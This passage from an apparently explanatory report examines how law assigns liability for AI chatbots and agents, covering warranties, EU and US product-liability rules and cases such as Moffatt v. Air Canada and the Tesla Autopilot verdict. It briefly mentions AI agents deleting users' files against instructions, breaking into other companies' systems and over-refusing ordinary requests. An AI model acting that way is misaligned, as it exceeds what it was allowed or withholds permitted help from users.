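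Section 2-316 covers sellers who make an express promise and then disclaim it. A court first tries to read the promise and the disclaimer as consistent. If it can't reasonably do that, the disclaimer has no effect. A vendor that advertised a chatbot as checking every citation could not rely on a clause that promises nothing about accuracy. Sellers may still disclaim *implied* warranties, such as the unwritten promise that goods are fit for ordinary use, and much of the capitalised text in software terms does this.

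These rules may help chatbot customers less than they seem to, because they cover the sale of goods. Courts have often treated software on a disc as goods, but a monthly subscription to a model on the vendor's computers looks more like a service. A written contract that declares itself complete can also prevent a customer from relying on earlier advertising. A liability cap is separate from a disclaimer, so a customer might prove that the vendor broke its promise and still recover only a year's fees. The Code presumes such a cap unfair if consumer goods injure someone, but not if the buyer only loses money.

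### The overall impression

The FTC treats an advertisement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably about something that matters to their decision. It judges the overall impression, so a misleading headline is still deceptive when the small print corrects it, and a series of true statements can deceive too. If a commercial shows a father photographing his child's rash and getting a diagnosis, viewers will conclude that the chatbot diagnoses rashes, even with a disclaimer at the bottom of the screen. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that a customer lost money, which made its case against DoNotPay simpler. The EU and Britain have similar rules.

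Customers who sue on their own behalf often have to prove more. Tesla buyers have brought class actions over the company's "self-driving" promises. According to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*, Tesla argues that nobody has proved that every class member saw the statement on its website. Scott Winters could have a similar problem with any claim based on advertising.

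### Misuse that the seller could foresee

Product liability doesn't depend on a contract, so it can help people who never agreed to any terms. Florida courts use two tests for a defective design, and courts in other states use versions of one or both. A product fails the consumer-expectations test if it is less safe than ordinary buyers would expect when used as intended or in another way the seller could reasonably foresee. It fails the risk-utility test if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting it made the product unsafe.

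Because both tests cover foreseeable use, telling users not to do something doesn't by itself defeat a claim. Carmakers, for example, have to design for crashes even though crashing isn't an intended use of a car. A vendor that counts millions of medical questions a week should similarly expect some people to follow the answers without seeing a doctor, despite terms that advise against it.

The user's own conduct still matters. Most American states reduce damages by the injured person's share of the fault, and misuse that nobody could have foreseen may defeat the claim entirely. This is why the word "unforeseeable" mattered in OpenAI's answer to the Raines. Sellers also don't have to make their products foolproof, so a kitchen knife isn't defective just because someone can cut himself with it.

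### Unfair terms in Britain and the EU

In Britain, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 makes a term unenforceable against a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the two sides. A business can never exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. A 1993 EU directive has much the same test of fairness. Microsoft's Copilot terms require an unlimited indemnity from the user and cap what a free user can recover at $10. A court in Britain or the EU might well refuse to enforce that combination against a consumer.

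The EU's Digital Content Directive of 2019 also requires software to have the qualities that consumers can reasonably expect, taking into account the vendor's public statements, "particularly in advertising". The vendor can offer less only if it tells the customer specifically which feature falls short and the customer expressly and separately accepts that. A general clause about entertainment, far down in the terms, wouldn't qualify. A subscriber who bought a chatbot advertised for informed decisions could ask the vendor to fix it, reduce the price or end the contract.

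The 2019 EU directive covers many services that people get in exchange for personal data, which would include some free chatbots. The British rules on digital content mostly apply only when someone has paid. Neither set of rules does much to help people recover the largest losses, because the directive leaves damages to national law.

### How advertising decides what a product is for

Some laws apply only to products with a certain purpose, and regulators look for that purpose in the seller's advertising as well as its instructions. The EU's AI Act defines "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends, as specified in the instructions, the technical documentation and "promotional or sales materials and statements". The Act imposes its heaviest duties on systems whose intended purpose is a listed high-risk use, such as ranking job applicants or assessing people for credit.

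If a vendor runs a commercial in which a manager picks new staff with a chatbot, it has arguably given the chatbot a high-risk purpose, even if its usage policy forbids automated hiring. The EU AI Act's definition of "intended purpose" doesn't rank usage policies above advertising, so the vendor can't be sure that the policy would outweigh the commercial. The Act separately defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which providers of high-risk systems must consider when they assess risks. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these providers' duties for most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, until as late as December 2027.

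Medical-device law also takes advertising into account when determining what a product is for. The EU's Medical Device Regulation defines a product's purpose by its label, instructions and promotional material. In the United States, software counts as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can infer that intention from advertising, spoken statements and the product's design.

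Elon Musk's request for people to submit their MRIs to Grok looks like good evidence of a medical purpose under either system, because he ran the company that made Grok. OpenAI has been more careful with ChatGPT Health. Its statement that the product isn't intended for diagnosis helps its case but isn't conclusive, since a regulator can also look at what the product does when someone uploads test results.

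#### When a general chatbot escapes

A vendor that advertises its chatbot only for "questions" and "everyday tasks" can stay outside most of these rules, even if many people ask it about heart problems. European device law expressly excludes general-purpose software, even when people use it in healthcare. Under its rules, the FDA doesn't treat the maker of a legally marketed device as intending an unapproved use just because the maker knows that doctors use the device that way. By analogy, OpenAI's count of health questions might not be enough to show intent, but it could be when combined with an invitation to upload medical records.

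The American exemption for software that supports clinical decisions is also limited to software for healthcare professionals, so a hospital product might qualify even though the version for patients couldn't.

Under the AI Act, responsibility can move to the deployer. A recruiter who uses a general chatbot to rank applicants may become the provider of a high-risk system, with a provider's duties. This is reasonable if the vendor really sold a general tool, but much less fair if the recruiter got the idea from the vendor's customer stories.

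These rules give vendors a reason to write vague advertising and to publish restrictions they don't enforce. A written ban on medical use, for example, is some evidence that the vendor didn't intend that use. Product liability is harder to avoid this way, because courts consider what the seller could foresee as well as what it intended.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985, and member states must apply it from 9 December 2026. Under it, someone harmed by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless.

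The Directive expressly counts software as a product, including software that a company supplies free of charge in the course of business, but not non-commercial open-source software. A company that puts its own name on a product counts as the manufacturer, so a clinic that offers patients a chatbot under its own brand could be liable for it, along with the vendor of the underlying model. If the manufacturer is based outside the EU, the injured person can also claim against the product's importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in Europe.

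Under Article 15, a manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude or limit what it owes an injured person under the Directive. A $100 cap or a "use at your own risk" clause therefore has no effect in Europe for harm that the Directive covers.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. The court has to consider how the seller presented the product, its reasonably foreseeable uses, the needs of its intended users, and any ability to keep learning after sale. Advertising is part of the presentation, so if a vendor promotes a chatbot for health questions, people can expect it to handle them more safely than a chatbot sold for writing poems. Warnings are also part of the presentation, so the vendor's disclaimers count, but only as one circumstance among many.

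#### Proving a defect

The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. This would be difficult with a language model, whose developers often can't explain a particular answer, so the Directive makes it easier. A claimant with a plausible case can get relevant evidence from the company, and if the company doesn't hand it over, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned during foreseeable use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

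A company can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. It can normally also avoid liability if the defect arose after the product went on sale, unless the cause was a software update under its control or its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A vendor that changes its model every few weeks therefore stays responsible for those changes.

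The company can still cite user misuse as a defence. If the injured person was partly at fault, the court may reduce or refuse compensation. But the company can't pay less because a third party also contributed to the harm. If someone uses a defective tool to hurt a stranger, the stranger can claim the full amount from the manufacturer, which then has to pursue the user.

#### What it leaves out

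Only people can claim under the Directive, and only for certain kinds of harm. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts liability for harm to people with financial losses that an AI agent causes its user, which the Directive doesn't cover. The table applies the Directive's rules to harms like those in the earlier cases, assuming the harms happened in the EU, a defect caused them, and the vendor put the product on the market after 8 December 2026.

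| Harm | Covered? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A man with blood clots follows a chatbot's advice to stay at home | Yes | Personal injury |
| A teenager dies after a chatbot discusses suicide with him | Yes | Death |
| A stranger generates sexualised pictures of a woman | Possibly | Psychological harm counts only if it is medically recognised |
| An insurer pays lawyers to answer a chatbot's court papers | No | The claimant is a company and lost only money |
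| An agent deletes a company's customer records | No | The data were for professional use |
| An agent deletes someone's family photographs | Yes | Private data |
| An agent orders the wrong sofa | No | The buyer lost only money |

The table's first two answers depend on whether a chatbot's bad advice can count as a product defect, which courts haven't settled. According to the preamble, information isn't a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court decided a case about an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours, when the columnist had meant minutes. One reader suffered a skin reaction, and the court held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A vendor could argue that a chatbot's answer is information too, like a newspaper column. The better reply is probably that the chatbot's answer was produced by defective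 software, whereas the newspaper's paper and ink had nothing to do with the columnist's mistake.

The Directive's start date may also exclude existing services such as ChatGPT, which has been available since 2022. In May 2026 the European Union corrected the text so that it covers products placed on the market "after 8 December 2026". The preamble treats a substantial modification as a new supply, so a major new model might bring ChatGPT under the Directive while a small update would not, though lawyers will presumably dispute which updates are substantial.

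#### Which countries have enacted it

Several member states will miss the deadline. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law. Twelve other countries had draft laws, seven had taken early steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had shown no public progress.

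Germany has since joined the countries with a law. The parliamentary vote was announced for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and the Bundestag passed the bill that month (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). The law applies from 9 December and covers apps, cloud services and AI systems. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a bill in November, with a proposed starting date of 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, 2026, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*). Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Januschewsky, who is about to release his own app, thinks the new rules matter more than the AI Act for small firms that build software.

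The delay affects injured people because an EU directive generally can't impose duties on a private company until the member state puts it into national law. An Austrian injured by a chatbot in January may have to rely on the old Austrian rules, which the courts must interpret in line with the Directive as far as they can. If that isn't enough, she might be able to sue the Austrian state for implementing the Directive late, but recovering her hospital costs that way would be slow.

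The Directive also sets a common standard, so countries can't make the new rules much stricter or more lenient, with a few exceptions. Finland doesn't let companies avoid liability by showing that a defect was undiscoverable, while Germany mostly does. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed softer wording for when proof is excessively difficult, which could help claimants but may conflict with the Directive.

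The Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who sue over a company's carelessness, but withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps this left, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies behind one AI system. Members of the European Parliament disagree about reviving the directive. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Green member: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative".

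### American statutes and bills

The United States has no equivalent of the Directive, but California has two narrower laws, both in force since 1 January 2026. Under AB 316, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. For example, if an agent deletes a customer's files after she told it not to, the vendor can't argue in its defense that the agent acted on its own.

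AB 316 removes one defense but doesn't create a new right to sue. Companies can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault, including the user. OpenAI could still make its argument about Adam Raine's misuse, though a jury might not accept it.

AB 489 forbids companies to use words in an AI product's advertising or functions to imply that a licensed health professional is giving the advice. State licensing boards can enforce it, and each use of a forbidden term counts as a separate violation. A company would clearly break the law if its chatbot introduced itself as a psychiatrist and invented a licence number, but probably not if the chatbot gave a detailed diagnosis without claiming a title. The law therefore fits Character.AI's invented therapists much better than it fits ChatGPT.

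A New York bill, S7263, would go further by making a chatbot's owner liable if the chatbot gave substantive advice that would amount to unlicensed practice if a person gave it, in fields including medicine and law. Users could sue, and the owner couldn't avoid liability by telling them they were talking to a machine. The bill cleared a state Senate committee in early 2026.

The bill is the only one of these American measures that would directly stop a vendor from answering a professional question and then disclaiming the answer. But unlicensed practice is a vague offence, so a cautious vendor might refuse to explain a lease or a blood test to anyone in New York. The bill also exempts developers that license their technology to the chatbot's owner, so a small firm that built a product on someone else's model could carry the liability alone.

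U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defective design, failure to warn and breach of an express warranty. That would settle whether chatbots are products and whether warranty law covers them. The bill would also restrict contract terms that waive users' rights or unreasonably limit liability, and it would let state attorneys general bring cases.

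The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Interest in liability has continued, partly because AI agents broke into other companies' systems. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push to impose civil and criminal liability for misuse on both the makers and users of advanced models. Such a law could increase users' legal risk as well as vendors', depending on how Congress wrote it.

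### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto after a grandmother's death. The chatbot on Air Canada's website said that customers could claim the airline's reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the reduction a few days later. Air Canada refused because its policy, which was on a page linked in the chatbot's answer, didn't allow claims after travel.

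Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body for small claims. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), he found that the airline had made a negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, a total of C$812.02.

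Rivers also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have followed the link, because customers had no reason to think that one part of Air Canada's website was more reliable than another. This is the decision's most useful point for other cases, since a vendor that contradicts itself can't automatically expect the customer to find the correct version.

The case is a limited precedent because other courts don't have to follow a small-claims tribunal, and Air Canada gave the tribunal little evidence. The airline was also a deployer answering a question about its own fares, on which it was the obvious authority. It would be harder to argue that OpenAI is an authority on a user's blood clots. But the decision closely fits a company like Microsoft if its assistant gives a customer the wrong price for a Microsoft subscription.

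### Tesla's Autopilot

The best-known American verdict about a gap between advertising and instructions concerns a Tesla Model S that crashed in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving home with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her date, Dillon Angulo.

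Tesla's Autopilot was a driver-assistance system that required constant attention. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the instructions warned drivers to use it only on divided highways without stop signs or cross traffic. But Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, talked about "superhuman sensors" and said that human intervention would soon make driving less safe. In a 2016 video, which later turned out to have been staged, Tesla told viewers that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons".

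Tesla blamed McGee, who was looking for his phone, using Autopilot on the wrong kind of road and pressing the accelerator. An earlier jury had cleared Tesla over a crash in which the driver had been drinking. But Benavides and Angulo were bystanders, so nobody could say they had ignored a warning.

Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom ruled that the jury could consider whether Autopilot was defective because drivers could switch it on where it wasn't designed to work, and because it did too little to keep their attention. When McGee ignored the car's warnings, he got a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot until he put the car in park and back into drive. He had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, including one on the day of the crash.

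#### The verdict

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. The jury valued the suffering of Benavides's parents at $59 million, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, and Tesla owed 33% of that, about $19.5 million. Tesla also owed Angulo $23.1 million, which implies that the jury put his losses at about $70 million. Another $200 million in punitive damages brought Tesla's total to roughly $243 million. McGee had settled separately. Under the EU's new directive, the victims could have claimed all their compensation from Tesla, because a third party's fault doesn't reduce what a manufacturer owes.

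The verdict doesn't show how much the advertising influenced the jury. In its motion to overturn the result, Tesla (2025) argued that it had provided extensive warnings, that McGee was the sole cause of the injuries, and that Musk's statements had unfairly prejudiced the jury. Judge Bloom rejected the motion in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supported" the verdict (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Electrek (2026), whose coverage of the case is unsympathetic to Tesla, notes that the company had turned down a $60 million settlement. Hanson Bridgett reports that the court also criticised the plaintiffs as "misleading" for taking statements out of context.

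#### The appeal

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the case as pending in August.

*U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* sets out business groups' objections. The plaintiffs had argued that the car needed a map-based limit on where Autopilot worked, a camera to watch the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The Chamber replies that no car in 2019 would have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs said only that cars with Autopilot needed these features, so a carmaker could reduce its legal risk by leaving out driver assistance altogether, even if that made driving more dangerous.

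The argument about incentives is serious, and vendors could make it about chatbots that answer medical questions. But it leaves out that Autopilot may encourage drivers to look away from the road. A driver of an ordinary car knows that it won't steer itself while he looks for his phone. If a feature encourages people to look away, it is reasonable to ask its maker for protections that other cars don't need.

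The punitive damages look more vulnerable. Florida generally limits them to three times the compensation, and Tesla argues that only its own share of the compensation, about $42.6 million, should count, which would lower the maximum to about $128 million. The Chamber adds that Florida law bars punitive damages entirely if a product met all industry standards.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, and his counterparts in Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the judgment against Tesla or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Only a month earlier, Florida had sued OpenAI and sought to hold Sam Altman personally liable. The two positions aren't strictly inconsistent, since the OpenAI suit relies heavily on what the company told the public, but Tesla also made some remarkable public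 statements.

#### The product names

California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". In December 2025 the department adopted an administrative judge's finding that both names broke state law. Tesla had told buyers that the cars needed an attentive driver, but the judge didn't think these warnings corrected the impression the names gave.

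The judge had recommended a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state. The department gave the company time to change its marketing instead. By February 2026 Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and was calling the other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", so it avoided the suspension. It then sued to overturn the finding.

The new name costs Tesla very little, and buyers can learn from it something they previously had to find in the manual. The change came years after the department filed its accusations in 2022, and Tesla sold a great many cars in the meantime.

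### From cars to chatbots

The *Benavides* case suggests that a chief executive's boasts can reach a jury even when the manual is accurate. Sam Altman's comparison of OpenAI's agents to a chief of staff could become evidence in the same way. The strikeouts resemble the self-harm flags that the Raines say OpenAI's software produced. In both cases the company had a system that detected dangerous use, and the plaintiffs say it responded too weakly.

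Other parts of the case are harder to apply to chatbots. American courts are still deciding whether a chatbot is a product, as a car is. A car injures someone directly, but a chatbot usually causes harm through a decision the user makes after reading its words, sometimes over several months, which gives the vendor more room to blame someone else. Vendors may also argue that the US Constitution protects a chatbot's answers as speech, an argument that carmakers can't make about brakes.

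The remedy is also harder to design for AI. Tesla knew which roads suited Autopilot and could have used a map to switch it off elsewhere. AI vendors have no comparable way to separate safe questions from dangerous ones, because the same question about numbness in the thigh may come from someone who sat awkwardly or someone with a blood clot.

Chatbot users have a better case than McGee had in one respect. He had a driving licence, could see the road and knew how to stop the car. A patient who asks a chatbot whether his symptoms are dangerous may be unable to tell that the answer is wrong, so a court has less reason to blame him for missing the mistake.

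## What a coherent allocation of responsibility would need

Courts usually decide who should have prevented a loss after it has happened. Vendors, deployers and users could make better decisions if they knew beforehand. A simple rule from the economic analysis of accidents is that the loss should fall on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). A party that has to pay for accidents has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, but no others.

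### Who can prevent an error most cheaply

Suppose a chatbot fills in insurance applications. In one of every 2,000 uses, it makes an error that costs the user $10,000, perhaps by leaving out an illness so that the insurer later refuses to pay. The expected loss is $5 per use. The vendor could have a second model check every form, which would cost $1 per use and halve the errors. The user could check the form herself, which would take $4 worth of her time and catch 60% of the errors that reached her.

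| Precautions taken | Expected loss left, per use | Total cost if the user's check costs $4 | Total cost if it costs $0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Vendor's fix | $2.50 | $3.50 | $3.50 |
| User's check | $2.00 | $6.00 | $2.50 |
| Both | $1.00 | $6.00 | $2.50 |

The vendor's fix is worth buying because it costs $1 and saves $2.50. The user's check costs $4 but saves only $3, or $1.50 if the vendor has already made the fix. The best result is therefore the fix without the check, although half the errors remain.

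If a disclaimer leaves the whole loss with the user, the vendor would spend $1 per use on the fix and save nothing. It could try to charge $1 more, which a well-informed customer would pay. But customers can't tell one error in 2,000 from one in 4,000, so a rival without the fix looks just as good and costs less. The user has no reason to check either. Over a million uses, the result is 500 errors instead of 250.

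A liability cap can have the same effect. If the vendor owes at most $240 per error (a year's fees at $20 a month), the fix saves it only 6 cents per use. The fix would pay for itself only if the cap were at least $4,000. Even with no cap, the vendor would lose money on the fix if fewer than 40% of injured users recovered their losses.

The result changes for a professional, such as an insurance broker who already reads every application before signing it. If his check costs 50 cents, it is worth doing with or without the vendor's fix. Once he checks, the fix saves exactly the $1 it costs, so it hardly matters whether the vendor buys it. The loss should then fall mainly on the broker, because he would have less reason to read the applications if the vendor paid for every mistake. The same reasoning supports holding lawyers responsible for invented citations.

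The principle minimises total cost without regard to fairness, so it could excuse a man who uses an image tool to humiliate a stranger if the vendor could have blocked him for a few cents. A court also can't work out the cheapest precaution without knowing how often the product fails and what a fix would cost, and vendors rarely publish those figures.

### Five requirements

#### One statement of intended use

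A vendor should write down what its product is for and base its advertising, usage policy and model training on that description. Customers familiar with any one of these would then know what to expect from the others.

Doctronic, an American company, calls its free medical chatbot the world's "#1 AI Doctor", and adds that it does not practise medicine or provide medical advice. Elsewhere on the site, the company invites visitors to describe their symptoms and get "a diagnosis and treatment plan in minutes". Under its *Terms of Service* as of November 2026, users agree not to make significant health decisions based solely on the answers. If Doctronic had to make a single statement, it would have to either stand behind the diagnosis or withdraw the invitation.

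Vendors can object that nobody can list every use of a general-purpose chatbot. If required to try, they might write only "answers questions", or train the model to refuse anything not on the list. A workable requirement would therefore cover only the uses a vendor promotes and those its own statistics show to be common and risky. OpenAI would have to list health questions, but not every odd request.

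#### Duties that people can carry out

A duty prevents harm only if the person who has it can recognise the danger and act on it. Otherwise it just determines who pays for the harm. For example, a patient can give a chatbot an accurate list of his medicines, but he can't check whether two of them are dangerous together without asking someone who knows.

This requirement could reward ignorance. A vendor that never examines its customers' conversations would know less about the risks and so bear less responsibility, while a user could avoid responsibility by never learning how the product works. Responsibility should therefore also depend on what each party could have found out with reasonable effort. A large vendor could find out a great deal, because it can test its model on thousands of cases before anyone relies on it.

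Users also differ in ability, and a vendor often can't tell a nurse from a worried parent. Separate products help, because OpenAI can expect more of a hospital that buys ChatGPT for Healthcare than of someone using ordinary ChatGPT at home.

#### Rules that the vendor enforces or withdraws

A rule a vendor never enforces does little to prevent harm, but the vendor can still cite it after an accident. Withdrawing such rules would make the remaining ones easier to find and take seriously.

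The case against strict enforcement is quite strong. OpenAI could enforce its ban on self-harm content to the letter only by monitoring private conversations more closely and punishing people in distress. Rules can be useful without strict enforcement, as speed limits are even though police don't stop every speeding driver. A vendor could still be consistent by publishing what it does when it detects a breach, such as offering crisis support instead of closing the account, and then doing it.

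A vendor should also lose the right to blame an injured user for a policy breach that its systems detected and allowed. Some vendors might then stop looking for breaches, so this rule would work only alongside a duty to monitor for the gravest dangers.

#### Someone who can pay

An injured person needs to be able to sue a defendant with money or insurance without first working out which of four companies caused the error. That defendant can then recover from the other companies. If the law leaves responsibility with a user who has no savings, or with a two-person firm that built an app on someone else's model, the injured person in practice bears the loss.

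Small firms might not be able to buy the insurance. The head of Testudo, a start-up that sells AI cover, told S&P Global (2026) that traditional insurers were worried about "silently covering a risk that they don't really understand". He has an interest in saying so, but FFNews' *Armilla AI Raises Lloyd’s-Backed Coverage to $25M* (2026) also reports that insurers increasingly exclude or restrict AI risks. Armilla's policies cover up to $25 million per organisation, which would be plenty for most chatbot errors but is about a tenth of the verdict against Tesla.

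The terms of compulsory insurance would matter as much as the amount of cover. The Decoder's *Lloyd’s insurers launch first AI chatbot error policies* describes an earlier Armilla product that pays when a chatbot performs significantly worse than expected. Under those terms, a chatbot that had always made one serious error in 2,000 uses might not trigger a payment when it made the next one, so compulsory insurance would have to cover ordinary errors too.

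#### Public figures on enforcement and harm

Vendors should publish how often they enforce each important rule, how many serious injuries they learn of and what they changed afterwards. Without this information, outsiders cannot tell whether a precaution is worthwhile.

Raw counts can mislead. A vendor that searches hard for injuries will report more of them than one that doesn't, and newspapers will probably call it the more dangerous company. Reports about suicide or illness could also expose the people involved. Regulators could reduce both problems by setting common definitions and having outsiders check a sample of confidential records. A small developer could report much less than a company with a billion users.

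### Companies that accept responsibility

Some companies already accept more responsibility than AI vendors usually do. Each arrangement below covers a narrow use, which makes the risk easier to price.

#### Garfield, an AI law firm

Garfield.Law uses an AI system to guide businesses in England and Wales through recovering unpaid debts in the small claims court, from the first demand up to trial. In spring 2025, Garfield.Law became the first purely AI-based firm authorised by the regulator for solicitors.

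The Solicitors Regulation Authority explains in *SRA approves first AI-driven law firm* that named solicitors at the firm, Garfield, are responsible for everything its system produces and "for anything that goes wrong". Garfield must carry insurance, as all regulated law firms do. The regulator's minimum for a limited company has been £3 million per claim, which is ample for Garfield because it began by recovering debts of up to £10,000, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*.

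The client has to approve every step, but doing so doesn't make them responsible for the firm's mistakes. The system also can't propose case law, the most notorious source of errors in chatbot-drafted papers, and this restriction is much more useful than a warning to check the citations.

Garfield avoids another risk in a less satisfying way. It does not advise clients on the merits of their cases, according to The Global Legal Post's *Legal regulator approves first AI-driven law firm*. A business may therefore get help pursuing a hopeless claim, and the supposed debtor will have to respond. The solicitors' insurance mainly protects clients, so it would probably do little for someone in the position of the insurer Nippon Life.

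Few results are known. Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* (2026) reported a victory in June, but one win doesn't show how often the system makes mistakes.

#### Doctronic in Utah

Besides its free chatbot, Doctronic runs a service in Utah that renews existing prescriptions. The AI asks the patient about side effects, other medicines and recent illnesses, then approves the renewal or refers the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

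Utah permits this under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. The state agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules against Doctronic for 12 months, with one possible extension. Injured patients keep all their legal claims, and Doctronic promised to cover the state's losses. Doctronic must also send the state monthly reports, disclose any harm it learns of, and get approval before mentioning the agreement in its advertising.

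The agreement does not require Doctronic to carry insurance. The company told Fortune (2026) that it had a malpractice policy covering the AI, which would hold the system to the same legal standards as a doctor. But Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) noted in March that Doctronic's terms disclaimed liability for the system.

Doctronic has since largely closed that gap. In the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's medical licensing board, officials list new terms "to clarify liability" among the improvements to the pilot. The November terms treat the company's two AI services very differently:

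| | Free chatbot | Utah renewals |
|---|---|---|
| Stated role | Health information, not medical advice | The named doctor's practice of medicine |
| Most the company will pay | $200 or six months' fees, whichever is greater | The limits of its insurance |
| User covers claims over the AI's errors | Possibly, if the user misused the service | No, unless the user gave false information or broke the terms |

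Doctronic doesn't give the insurance limits in its terms, so a patient can't tell whether the insurance would be enough to cover a stroke. She also normally has to take disputes to arbitration. Even so, the contract is far better for her than the usual contract.

The two columns also show what a duty to check can cost. Users of the free chatbot must verify its answers with a professional, and Doctronic charged $39 for a video visit with a doctor when it applied to Utah. In the insurance example, even a $4 check cost more than it saved. The visit is worth the money for a serious symptom, provided the user knows the symptom is serious.

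Each renewal counts as the named doctor's practice of medicine, even if the doctor never looks at it. The doctor may therefore carry the blame for a decision that software made, which fits Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone. Utah promised not to discipline doctors merely for being the named prescriber, but a patient could still sue.

Under the agreement, doctors check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy, and every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it does. They then review 5–10% of renewals each month. In April 2026 the medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused because doctors were still reviewing every decision (*Medical Board Doctronic Response*, 2026).

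Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the results of the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second doctor then reviewed the disputed cases, which brought the share of recommended renewals approved by at least one doctor to 97%. When the AI declined to renew, doctors thought it too cautious 31% of the time.

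These figures are encouraging, but the sample is small and Doctronic's own doctors did the reviewing. The state has started an independent evaluation. After about three months, the state office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit. Since a doctor approved every renewal in this period, the results don't show what happens when the AI acts alone.

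No known case has tested the insurance. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts had not worked out the company's responsibility, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet". Utah still added three similar pilots in October, one of which lets an AI issue first prescriptions for acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

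#### Copyright indemnities

Vendors accept responsibility for copyright claims more readily than for harm to users' health or finances. In 2023 Microsoft promised to defend business customers sued for copyright infringement over Copilot's output, and to pay any judgment or settlement. OpenAI and other large vendors made similar promises. These promises normally apply only if the customer left the vendor's filters on and did not try to copy someone's work.

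The cheapest-preventer principle supports this arrangement. The vendor chose the training data and can filter the output, while a customer has no practical way to compare a paragraph with everything ever published. The conditions are also reasonable, because a customer can easily leave a filter on.

Vendors probably promise indemnity more because of commercial pressure than principle. Individuals have less bargaining power than large companies, and Copilot's consumer terms require them to indemnify Microsoft rather than the reverse.

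There is little public record of vendors paying out on these promises. Copyright owners have mostly sued vendors directly over training data. In 2025, for example, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a suit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Offering an indemnity may therefore have cost vendors little, and it is weak evidence that they would accept responsibility for medical or legal errors.

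#### Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot

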